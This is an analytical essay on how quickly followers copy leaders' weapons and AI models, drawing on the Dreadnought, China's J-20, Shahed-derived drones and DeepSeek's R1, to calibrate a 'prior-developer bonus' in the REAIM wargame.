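China's attempt to match American stealth fighters is a better test of how fast a stronger follower can learn from a leader than the failed nuclear bomb programs after 1970, because most of the states behind those programs were short of experienced engineers and well-run institutions. China had a booming industry, plenty of money and a lot of stolen American data. It still needed about 20 years to put its first stealth fighter, the J-20, into service, and the aircraft was probably not as good as its American rival, the F-22.

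Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this is now normal for advanced weapons. They challenge what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a follower doesn't have to pay for the leader's research or repeat its mistakes, and can spend the savings on improving the design. Gilli and Gilli accept that this worked well around 1900, but think that growing complexity has since removed most of the advantage. They claim only that China can't catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it is bound to fail.

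The prior-developer bonus in the REAIM game is a simple version of the same advantage. If Gilli and Gilli are right, a bonus of 10 points per earlier developer may be about right for a simple weapon but far too large for a fighter aircraft.

### How complexity gets in the way

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any component can interfere with another, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. With 300 components there are about 45,000 pairs, and with 300,000 there are about 45 billion. The components in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the exceptions, and fixing one problem can create another.

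Each component also leaves less room for error. In a modern jet engine, a rotating part that is off by a tenth of a millimetre may not work with the rest. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating send very little radar energy back to the enemy, but three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil this effect. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the newer F-35 on 5.6 million. A small mistake in any of those lines might ground the aircraft.

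A follower therefore needs laboratories, test sites, skilled staff and past experience to use someone else's knowledge. Gilli and Gilli call this absorptive capacity. A century ago, industrial countries already had most of what they needed. Car makers could switch to aircraft during the First World War, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. The tools and skills for building a stealth fighter have few civilian uses, so a strong car or phone industry no longer helps much.

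The Soviet Union ran into this problem with submarine propellers. A spy ring led by John Walker helped it learn how the United States made very quiet propellers, but making them required more accurate milling machines than the Soviets had.

The knowledge has also become harder to steal because more of it is tacit, meaning know-how that isn't written down. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft to enter service, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35, so an engineer who defects today can explain only a small piece of the aircraft. Stolen plans may also leave out what makes the design work. Kelly Johnson, who had led the design of some of the world's most advanced aircraft, believed the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so unaerodynamic. It flew only because software adjusted the controls many times a second, and that software drew on more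 than 20 years of earlier work.

Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a material for its nuclear warheads, it found few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left or retired. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. The example is a little weaker than it looks, though, because better records might have saved much of that time. Some of the lost knowledge could perhaps have been written down.

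### Germany catches up with the Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a battleship that was faster than older ones and had the firepower of two or three of them. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Germany's. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience in building large warships, and its leaders made catching up harder. German shipyards had known about battleships with only big guns since 1903 but kept designing the older type until late 1905. The head of the navy, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, held back research on turbines because he feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support.

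Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany nevertheless had comparable ships within three to five years. German companies were making modern turbines by 1910 or 1911. Six inches of Krupp's armour stopped shells about as well as eight inches of a British maker's. Germany had neglected fire control, the equipment for aiming at distant ships, but it caught up in that too and may have taken the lead by 1915.

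Other navies also responded quickly. The Spectator (1907) reported that Britain's rivals knew all about the Dreadnought by then and had laid down ships they considered superior. This shows how openly the basic idea had spread, but it is little evidence of the ships' quality. The French claimed to have the more powerful armament with four 12-inch guns against the Dreadnought's ten.

Germany's success is weak evidence for the value of copying, because Gilli and Gilli say that it had fairly limited access to British technology and made little use of it. Germany succeeded largely because Krupp and the German chemical industry were already excellent. In the game's terms, it had a high base chance and gained little from the bonus.

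### China and the F-22

The F-22 entered service in 2005. Besides being stealthy, it can supercruise, which means flying faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in its exhaust. Its software combines data from many sensors into one picture for the pilot.

China had far more outside help than Germany. Hackers entered the Pentagon's servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble an older fighter, the Su-27, and Western aerospace companies opened plants in China.

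China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, tested the J-20 in 2010 and commissioned it in 2017. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-20's sides, rear and small extra wings near its nose were too visible to radar. Its engines couldn't manage supercruise, even though China had spent about $22 billion on developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The engine intended for the aircraft exploded in a ground test in 2015. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines.

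China doesn't seem to have saved much money either. Gilli and Gilli quote an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They call this a saving of 14% to 20%, though at those prices it would be 16% to 30%. The price of one aircraft is a poor measure anyway, because a stolen design saves on research but not on materials or labour.

Their stronger evidence that a more advanced country would also have struggled comes from the F-22. The United States stopped making it in 2011, and a study that its air force commissioned in 2017 put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for 194 aircraft. Much of the money would presumably have gone to tools and suppliers rather than to recovering forgotten knowledge, but another country copying the aircraft would have to pay for those too.

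### How fair the comparison is

Gilli and Gilli compare the ships' speed, armour, guns and fire control to judge whether Germany had caught up. They then check the result against the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The J-20 and the F-22 have never fought each other, so the evidence on China is more indirect. Gilli and Gilli infer that the J-20's sensor software is weak from Chinese media reports of trouble with its flight-control software, which is easier to write. Some of their claims about engines come from anonymous sources. They also point to older Chinese fighters, such as the carrier-based J-15, which is a copy of a Russian aircraft and can take off with only half its fuel or only four missiles. This evidence makes it likely that the J-20 of 2018 was inferior to the F-22, but it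 is less useful for judging how large the gap was.

The two periods also start from different events, Germany's three to five years from the Dreadnought's appearance and China's 20 years from the start of its own project.

| | Germany and the Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower starts its build-up or project | 1890 | Late 1990s |
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's version arrives | About 1909 to 1911 | 2017 |
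| Delay after the original | 3 to 5 years | 12 years |
| Equal to the original? | Roughly, and better in some respects | Probably not |

By the same measure, China took about three times as long as Germany and ended up with a worse copy. This still supports Gilli and Gilli's argument, but less strongly than the comparison of five years with 20.

The comparison also can't show how much China gained from the United States. The F-22 took about 20 years to develop in a country that had already built stealth aircraft. China took about as long to develop the J-20, although it started out able to build only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli conclude that copying saved China almost no time. But a country starting so far behind would normally need longer than the leader did, so the similar development times could mean that copying helped a lot. The prior-developer bonus is supposed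 to measure the difference that stolen data and foreign engineers made, but nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without them.

### Whether a follower needs an equal weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology might become "lootable", in work that Gilli and Gilli criticise. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to their article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the journal *International Security* that includes Gilli and Gilli's reply. Whether a follower has caught up depends on the test used. China was still behind in 2018 if its weapon had to be as good as the original. If the weapon only had to be good enough for China's own plans, the answer depends on what those plans were.

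A different weapon may be enough. The political scientist Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), accepts the argument for very advanced systems but notes that much of the military technology that spreads, such as cruise missiles, is a good deal easier to master. Gilli and Gilli had already partly answered this point in their article. Countermeasures can cancel an enemy's advantage, but they don't give a state the same ability, and a state that wants to control the skies needs fighters. Missiles might be enough if Korbash only wants to keep Idaska's aircraft away from its coast, but they won't let it fly over Idaska.

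A country may also make up for having a worse weapon by building enough of them. Kazianis (2026), in *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat US Military*, uses Lanchester's square law, a 1916 equation in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. If Chinese jets outnumbered American ones three to one, each American jet would have to be nine times as good as each Chinese one for the forces to be equal. For 194 F-22s to match 500 J-20s, each F-22 would have to be about 6.6 times as good as each J-20.

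The law assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at every enemy. Stealth is meant to prevent this, so the law probably exaggerates the value of numbers here. The United States also has hundreds of F-35s. But Kazianis is right that a follower can win without building the better aircraft.

There is still a limit to how much quality a follower can give up. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), in reply to Farley, the Gillis say that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, an aircraft that flew 200 times a year would have an 18% chance of losing its engine within the year. A follower can sometimes design around such a weakness. The J-20, for example, has two engines, and at the same failure rate the chance of both failing independently on one flight would be one in a million.

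### The record by 2026

Chinese production has grown much faster than a reader of the 2019 article would have expected. In Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?*, aviation researcher Andreas Rupprecht is confident that China had received around 500 J-20s by mid-2026. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimates that output rose from about 20 a year in 2020 to about 120 by late 2025, according to OKDiario's *China ya produce más cazas furtivos que Estados Unidos y Rusia juntos*. He projects about 1,000 aircraft in service by 2030. China publishes no inventory, so analysts base these figures on serial numbers, satellite images and sightings of units.

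This is the best evidence for the critics. A fleet of that size matters even if each aircraft is inferior, and the US Defense Department thinks that J-20s and older J-16s, supported by radar aircraft, could complicate American operations. The fleet's size is weaker evidence against the claim that quality is hard to copy, because China may have either mastered the fine tolerances of stealth manufacturing or accepted looser ones, and a production count can't show which.

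The evidence from engines is mixed. In an older essay, *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, Sirrs predicted that engines would hold back China's stealth fighters, and they did for years. China has since replaced the Russian engines with its own WS-10 series, so the dependence that Gilli and Gilli described in 2018 is mostly over. But the WS-15, which should give the J-20 supercruise, is still not clearly in regular use. A prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023, but Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that the upgraded J-20As rehearsing in December 2026 for that year's Zhuhai airshow still had WS-10s. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the latest WS-10s may be powerful enough. Problems with the WS-15 would fit Gilli and Gilli's theory, while settling for the WS-10 would mean that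 China had decided it didn't need to match the F-22 in this respect.

China also has a second stealth fighter in service, the J-35, which can fly from aircraft carriers, and it is testing prototypes of the next generation. The J-35 fits the theory's emphasis on experience, since a country that has struggled to build one stealth fighter should find the next one easier. But that experience also gradually gives the follower what it lacked, which fits badly with the expectation that the American lead would last. The newer prototypes are weak evidence about copying, since no country has an aircraft of that generation in service to copy, but they do suggest that Chinese designers no longer depend on finished American models. The prototypes may take a while to enter service, since the J-20 took seven years after its first tests.

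A US Air Force analysis, described in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), supports the Gillis in a different way. It concludes that China gives advanced technology too much credit for American success with stealth, and that the Americans did well because they treated stealth as one part of a wider air operation. Knowing how to do this is hard to steal, but an air force has an obvious interest in believing that its skill matters more than its equipment. The analysis also concerns the use of stealth aircraft, so it is evidence about adoption capacity rather than about whether China can build them.

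### A bonus that shrinks with complexity

The simplest way to represent all this in the REAIM game would be to keep the full bonus at level I, give a flat 10 points at level II however many factions have succeeded, and give nothing at level III. But a higher level doesn't always mean greater complexity. Advanced software for faking videos may be easier to copy than a basic drone swarm, which has to work with aircraft, radios and sensors. Gilli and Gilli expect military AI to be hard to imitate because armed forces must fit it into their weapons by trial and error.

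Splitting complex projects into parts would be better. Suppose each part has a 40% chance of success per turn, finished parts stay finished, and the faction gets the capability once every part works. If another faction has already developed the capability, the chance rises by 10 percentage points for one part only, much as China could copy the outline of a stealth fighter more easily than its engine.

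| Parts in the project | Average turns with no earlier developer | Average turns with one earlier developer | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4% |

The bonus now shrinks by itself as projects become more complex, but only because the leader's success helps with a single part. If it helped with all three parts of a three-part project, the follower would save 23% of its time, slightly more than on a simple one. Complexity therefore protects a leader only when most of the parts depend on knowledge that rivals can't easily get, which is why tacit knowledge is so important to the Gillis' argument.

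The game would also have to account for absorptive capacity, for instance by giving the bonus only to factions that already hold related capabilities. It could require a die roll when a faction is granted access, since a faction that receives a complete design may still fail to build it.

Finally, research could produce inferior copies. With a target of 4, a roll of 5 or 6 might give a faction a weaker version of the capability, and a higher roll would still fail. A player with the weaker version would have to persuade the facilitator that many mediocre drones could beat a few excellent ones.

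## Armed drones: fast spread, and leaders who copy followers

Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Eighteen more countries got them between 2011 and 2019, most by buying them. The prior-developer bonus in the REAIM game helps only with research, so it doesn't apply to those purchases, even though the spread resembles the kind of race the bonus describes.

The counts come from *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a study of which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Through 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain armed drones, which Horowitz and his co-authors attribute to China's entry into the export market. Threats such as terrorism also played a part, and states that wanted more status were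 more likely to pursue armed drones.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs article by the same three authors, describes the purchases behind this result. Eleven of the eighteen countries bought armed drones from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies when they first acquired them. The United States sold armed drones only to France in the same period. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

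A new supplier that puts few conditions on its customers explains why the growth was so lopsided. Other things had changed by 2011 too. Years of American drone strikes, for instance, had shown every government what the weapon could do, but that should have raised demand in democracies as well, so it doesn't explain the imbalance.

### Buyers and developers

If eleven of the eighteen bought from China and France bought from the United States, at most six, including China itself, got their drones without buying from either. So while the number of countries with armed drones rose from three to 21, the number that had developed one rose much less. If the game's "already developed" is taken literally, only the number of developers affects the bonus.

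Only a small group of countries sells armed drones. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. From 2018 on, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made about 45 of them, China 18 and the United States six.

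Turkey started its own drone industry after failing to get American models, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. By 2021 it was the world's largest supplier, and all six countries that acquired their first military drones in 2022 bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The American refusal helped to create a competitor, whereas in the REAIM game a company that refuses to sell loses a sale and keeps its lead a little longer.

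### What export limits did

The main limit on American exports came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987 that now has 35 member countries. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members should almost always refuse to export these and may not export the factories that make them. China isn't a member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines and claims that the drones it sells fall just below the threshold.

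Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all bought Chinese armed drones after the United States turned down their requests for American ones. This is good evidence that American export limits changed who sold the drones, and therefore who gained influence over the buyers. The limits probably also slowed the spread somewhat, since Horowitz and colleagues expected it to speed up once the United States sold more freely.

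The regime can't have been the only obstacle, though. In July 2020 the United States stopped applying the strictest category to drones slower than 800 km/h, yet by CNAS's count it still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years. American restrictions on the weapons' use could have deterred some buyers, and large arms deals take years.

In September 2025 the State Department began reviewing drone exports the way it reviews fighter jet exports. Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, the large American armed drone. A Commerce Department rule of August 2026 eased controls on drones that fly for less than three hours but kept missile-technology controls on any drone with a range of 300 km or more, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export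 Controls For UAVs*.

The strictest category would not have covered the Iranian drone that Russia and the United States have since copied. The Shahed-136 flies up to 2,000 km, but its warhead weighs somewhere between 50 and 90 kg. Iran isn't a member of the regime, but even a member could have sold the drone, or a factory for it, without facing the strong presumption of refusal.

### From the Shahed-136 to the Geran-2

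The Shahed-136 has a triangular wing and a propeller at the back, and it destroys itself when it hits its target. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine. On 13 September, Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck near Kupiansk. Iran had built that drone, but it already carried the Russian name Geran-2, as CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* recounts. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

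Iran gave Russia the complete technical package, including blueprints, so Russia did not have to work out the design from examples, according to DroneXL's *Iran's drone blueprint gave Russia a mass-production weapon* (2026). In early 2023 Iran also sent hundreds of disassembled drones for Russian workers to put together, according to SAN's *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran*. Production then moved to Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan about 1,200 km from the Ukrainian lines. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso studied internal papers from the factory and concluded in *Highlights of Institute Assessment of Alabuga Drone Documents* that the Geran-2 was "fundamentally a copy".

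In the game, Iran's drone deal with Russia would be a grant of access, which takes effect immediately, but Russia needed roughly a year before its engineers produced their own variants. Russia also seems to have paid heavily for the knowledge. SAN puts the deal at $1.7 billion, and the Washington Post reported in 2023 that Russia planned to build 6,000 drones. If the deal covered all of them, each cost about $280,000, whereas UNIAN's *Shahed против LUCAS* cites an estimate of $20,000 to $50,000 for an Iranian-built Shahed. The difference would have paid for blueprints and training, and perhaps for Iran's willingness to sell to a country at war.

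Russian engineers have since improved the drone's range, airframe, payload and ability to evade air defences, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Major Developments at Alabuga SEZ Point to Significant Expansion*. The biggest change is the switch to jet engines, and the jet-powered Geran-4 has been in combat since May 2026. TWZ's *Russia's New Geran-5 Long-Range Kamikaze Drone Could Be Air-Launched* notes that the Geran-5 looks more like the Karrar, another Iranian drone, than the Shahed, and that it has a Chinese engine, according to Ukrainian accounts. So Russia may still be borrowing designs while it improves the one it bought.

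Russia's drone output has grown enormously, though nearly every figure comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has reasons to stress the threat. The agency's deputy head said that Russia ordered about 12,000 Shahed-type drones for 2024 and more than 100,000 for 2026, including decoys (Odessa Journal, *Vadym Skibitsky*, 2026). By late October 2026 the agency put production at about 10,000 drones a month, including roughly 4,000 jet-powered models and 2,000 Geran-2s, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusko obehnalo továrnu na Gerany frontovou obranou*.

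Estimates of Russia's drone production don't always agree. UNITED24 Media's *Russia could soon produce 500 Shahed and jet drones daily* gives a figure of about 142 drones a day for January 2026, or 4,400 a month, and projects that little more than half of the year's output will be strike drones. FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*, written about two months later, puts one factory's output at up to 5,500 Gerans a month. The upward trend is much more certain than any single number.

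Iran may now benefit from improvements made by its customer, Russia. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that Russia has begun re-exporting drones to Iran. David Albright, the institute's head, had earlier suggested that Iran could use updated Shaheds from Russia to improve its own. The prior-developer bonus doesn't include this effect, because a faction that already has a capability gains nothing when another side improves it.

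### The American copy

The United States had the world's most advanced drones but no cheap one-way attack drone. Under President Biden, a small Defense Department team began taking apart a Shahed that Ukraine had recovered. Horowitz, by then a senior Pentagon official, helped lead the work. In *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*, Jacobs cites a Wall Street Journal report that this was the first time in about half a century that the American military had copied a foreign weapon for its own use. The previous case was a Soviet pontoon bridge.

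The result is the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, from the Arizona company SpektreWorks. The Pentagon announced in December 2025 that it had fielded the drone, and on 28 February 2026 it confirmed the first combat use, in strikes on Iran (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). A Pentagon fact sheet gives a price of $10,000 to $55,000, about the same as the original's.

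| | Geran-2 (Russia) | LUCAS (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| How the copier got the design | Bought blueprints, kits and finished drones from Iran | Took apart a drone recovered in Ukraine |
| Time from first example to own version | About a year | About three years |
| Range | 2,000 km at first, later more | About 800 km |
| Warhead | 50 to 90 kg at first, later more | About 9 to 18 kg |
| Monthly output | About 2,000 in October 2026, besides the jet models | 1,500 planned, from five makers |

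LUCAS is a smaller weapon, so the American engineers copied the idea and the shape more than the performance. The United States also changed how it buys the weapon. The government owns the design, so it can hire several small manufacturers at once. In November 2026 the company Machina won a $9 million contract to show that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote sites, according to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026). *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the contract includes a new metal airframe.

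American engineers surely could have built such a drone without Iran's example, but they had no project to do so. Horowitz told the Journal that the United States was spending "zero dollars" on that kind of system before the copying began. Iran and Russia had shown that a slow, cheap drone was worth having. This affected what the Pentagon wanted to build more than its chance of succeeding. REAIM players don't need such a demonstration because they can read the full list of capabilities before the first turn.

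The case does support the game's rule in one respect, because the rule lets a leader gain from a weaker faction's success.

### Why copying was quick

The American LUCAS drone, modeled on Iran's Shahed-136, entered service about three years after a Shahed was found wrecked at Kupiansk. China's J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22. The difference fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that more complex weapons are harder to copy.

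The Shahed's parts are mostly ordinary. LUCAS also has a small petrol engine and a composite body about three metres long. A Ukrainian weapons researcher counted about 50 components from China and Taiwan in each Shahed, according to Odessa Journal's *Shahed drones now include up to 50 foreign-made components*. Anyone copying the drone can buy such parts instead of learning to make them.

The drawback is dependence on the seller. Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes Russia couldn't sustain its output without those parts. Russia is trying to make more of the materials itself. Báo Mới's *Nga có thể tăng gần 80% sản lượng UAV tự sát Geran* describes a planned carbon-fibre line that could supply another 28,000 airframes a year by 2029, though that figure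 is calculated from the amount of fibre, not taken from a production plan.

Tolerances are loose because the drone flies once, for a few hours, with nobody on board. If one drone in ten failed on the way, the attacker could make up for it by launching 11% more.

One-way drones also give the enemy examples to study. Some crash or are shot down nearly intact, so a country that launches thousands can't keep the design secret. Ukrainian intelligence has published an interactive 3D model of the Geran-4 and a list of its foreign components, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine's defence intelligence details Russia's new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*. But Russia had plenty of finished Shaheds and still paid for the blueprints, so examples alone may not be enough for a country with weaker engineers than America's.

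### Using drones well

Gilli and Gilli argued in 2016 that industrial, organisational and infrastructural constraints hold back the spread of drone warfare. A large drone that fires missiles and returns home needs long-range communications, intelligence about where to send it, and trained crews. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, published the same year, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted that drones would not be decisive in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down.

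The war in Ukraine supports only part of this. The early Shahed got around the communications problem because its operators programmed the target and route before launch. It couldn't hit moving targets, but a power station is fixed and its location is known. To attack targets like that, a military needs much less than the 2016 argument implies. CNAS notes that Iran has also supplied Shaheds and similar drones to armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis.

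Air defences shoot these drones down, but Russia keeps launching them because they are so cheap. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs $4 million to $7 million, as much as 80 to 140 Shaheds at $50,000 each, and its makers deliver only about 600 a year. Drones are vulnerable, as the sceptics said, but that matters less when shooting one down costs the defender more than losing it costs the attacker.

A sustained campaign does take organisation. Russia concentrates its strikes on the power grid and heating in winter, sends decoys to confuse the defenders, and has used Belarus to vary its routes. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* finds that growing production let Moscow strike more often and deeper, although most of the damage is still in the east and south-east. An army that bought a few hundred Shaheds couldn't do this. Four years of such attacks have not decided the war, which is what the 2016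 authors would have expected.

Ukraine also adapted, using small interceptor drones that became good at catching the slow Shahed. Russia responded with jet-powered drones. Janes reports that propeller models still outnumbered jets in Russia's attacks in August 2026, but Russia had launched five times as many jet drones in July as in June.

A copied design can be outdated soon after it is fielded. The United States fielded LUCAS, its version of a 2022 propeller drone, in December 2025. Within months Russia was sending a jet into combat because the propeller model had become too easy to shoot down. LUCAS can still be useful against an enemy without Ukraine's interceptors. However, CSIS doubts that the United States is organised to keep changing a design at Russia's pace, an ability it can't get from a captured drone.

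### How autonomous the drones are

The original Shahed would not count as having even level-I targeting AI in the REAIM game, because it flew to coordinates that a person had chosen.

Later Russian versions of the Shahed can change course or target in flight, which early ones could not do. The best evidence is a wreck from Ukraine that, according to SAN, held an AI computing platform, a high-resolution camera and a radio link for piloting the drone from Russia. The wreck doesn't prove that software chose any target. The radio link suggests that a person could still choose targets, and the computer perhaps helped to recognise objects or to navigate when the defenders jammed satellite signals.

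Most of the public evidence about LUCAS comes from its maker and its buyer. FlightGlobal reports that the drone can take off and land by itself, but ordinary autopilots can do that. The Pentagon calls LUCAS an autonomous system. Its research chief said in March 2026 that the drones "work very well so far" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to mass produce attack drone used in Iran war*). UNIAN relays the stronger claim that several LUCAS drones can coordinate and adapt during a mission, but it cites no test. If they can, that would be close to the game's swarming capability.

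Russia and the United States copied an airframe and a way of attacking, but it isn't clear that either copied any AI. The software could spread more slowly, because people who recover a wreck can identify the drone's computer but may not be able to read its program, which the maker can encrypt. It could also spread faster if a model that anyone can download turns out to be good enough.

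## Language models: how fast others reproduce a new ability

Software can spread faster than an airframe because a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. The best-documented case is the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and code. Since 2024, developers have repeatedly matched the new abilities of each other's models within months, and some let anyone download their models.

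Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps (a chain of thought) before they answer, are a good example. The American company OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent one, on 12 September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well on many tests. That gap of four months is shorter than a single turn of the REAIM game.

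### What DeepSeek had to work with

OpenAI published its scores in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the table, GPT-4o is an earlier OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, and R1-Zero is an experimental version of R1.

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
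| AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics exam | 9% | 45% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% | 76% | 72% |

Each company ran its own tests, so differences of a few points mean little.

OpenAI told its competitors that the problem could be solved and named the method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. It also published two graphs showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. A rival could reasonably conclude that spending money on this method would produce better results. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training problems.

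DeepSeek certainly had this information, but it may not have needed much of it. Its researchers had published a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO in early 2024, more than half a year before o1 appeared, and they later used it to train R1. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer gets this score:

score = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

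If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the four right ones. GRPO saves a lot of computing compared with PPO, an older algorithm that usually needs a second model of similar size to judge the answers.

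OpenAI researchers had published PPO in 2017, and by 2022 Google researchers had shown that models do better on hard problems when they write out their steps. This research was freely available to everyone and did not draw on o1. In the game, DeepSeek would get no bonus for it, because it was published before anyone had developed a reasoning model.

The rest was DeepSeek's own work. The company started from DeepSeek-V3, a large base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To make R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped the usual stage of showing the model worked examples, and rewarded it only for correct final answers in the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore trained R1 in several stages, beginning with thousands of worked examples. heise online's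 *Deepseek-R1* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, not counting the far more expensive base model.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and its role is disputed. OpenAI said in early 2025 that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, and repeated the charge a year later in a memo to a congressional committee (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In documents accompanying the peer-reviewed version of their study, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

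Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3 may have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly, because some of the web pages it was trained on contained many answers written by those models. They say they did not deliberately include such answers in the final phase of that training.

R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's account. It was trained with a reward for correct answers, which doesn't require anybody else's text, and OpenAI had published only a few examples of o1's raw reasoning, so there was little of it to copy. But outsiders can't fully check this account, because DeepSeek hasn't published its training data. Distillation could also have helped R1 more than R1-Zero, because R1 did learn from worked examples. DeepSeek probably didn't need o1's outputs to get a model to reason, but it is much harder to say how much it owed to OpenAI's older models.

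DeepSeek then helped others by publishing R1's method and trained parameters, which OpenAI had not done for o1. It also published several smaller models distilled from R1, which outperformed their original versions. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the study, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve the algorithms. In the game, publishing a model like this would resemble granting all seven other factions access at once, for nothing.

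### How long the lag is

The lag seems to have shortened a lot since 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning tasks, finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that R1 still hadn't caught up.

The broadest recent estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into a single index. It reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

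Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, illustrates the uncertainty in the May data. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159. Taken on its own, that range includes everything from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6.

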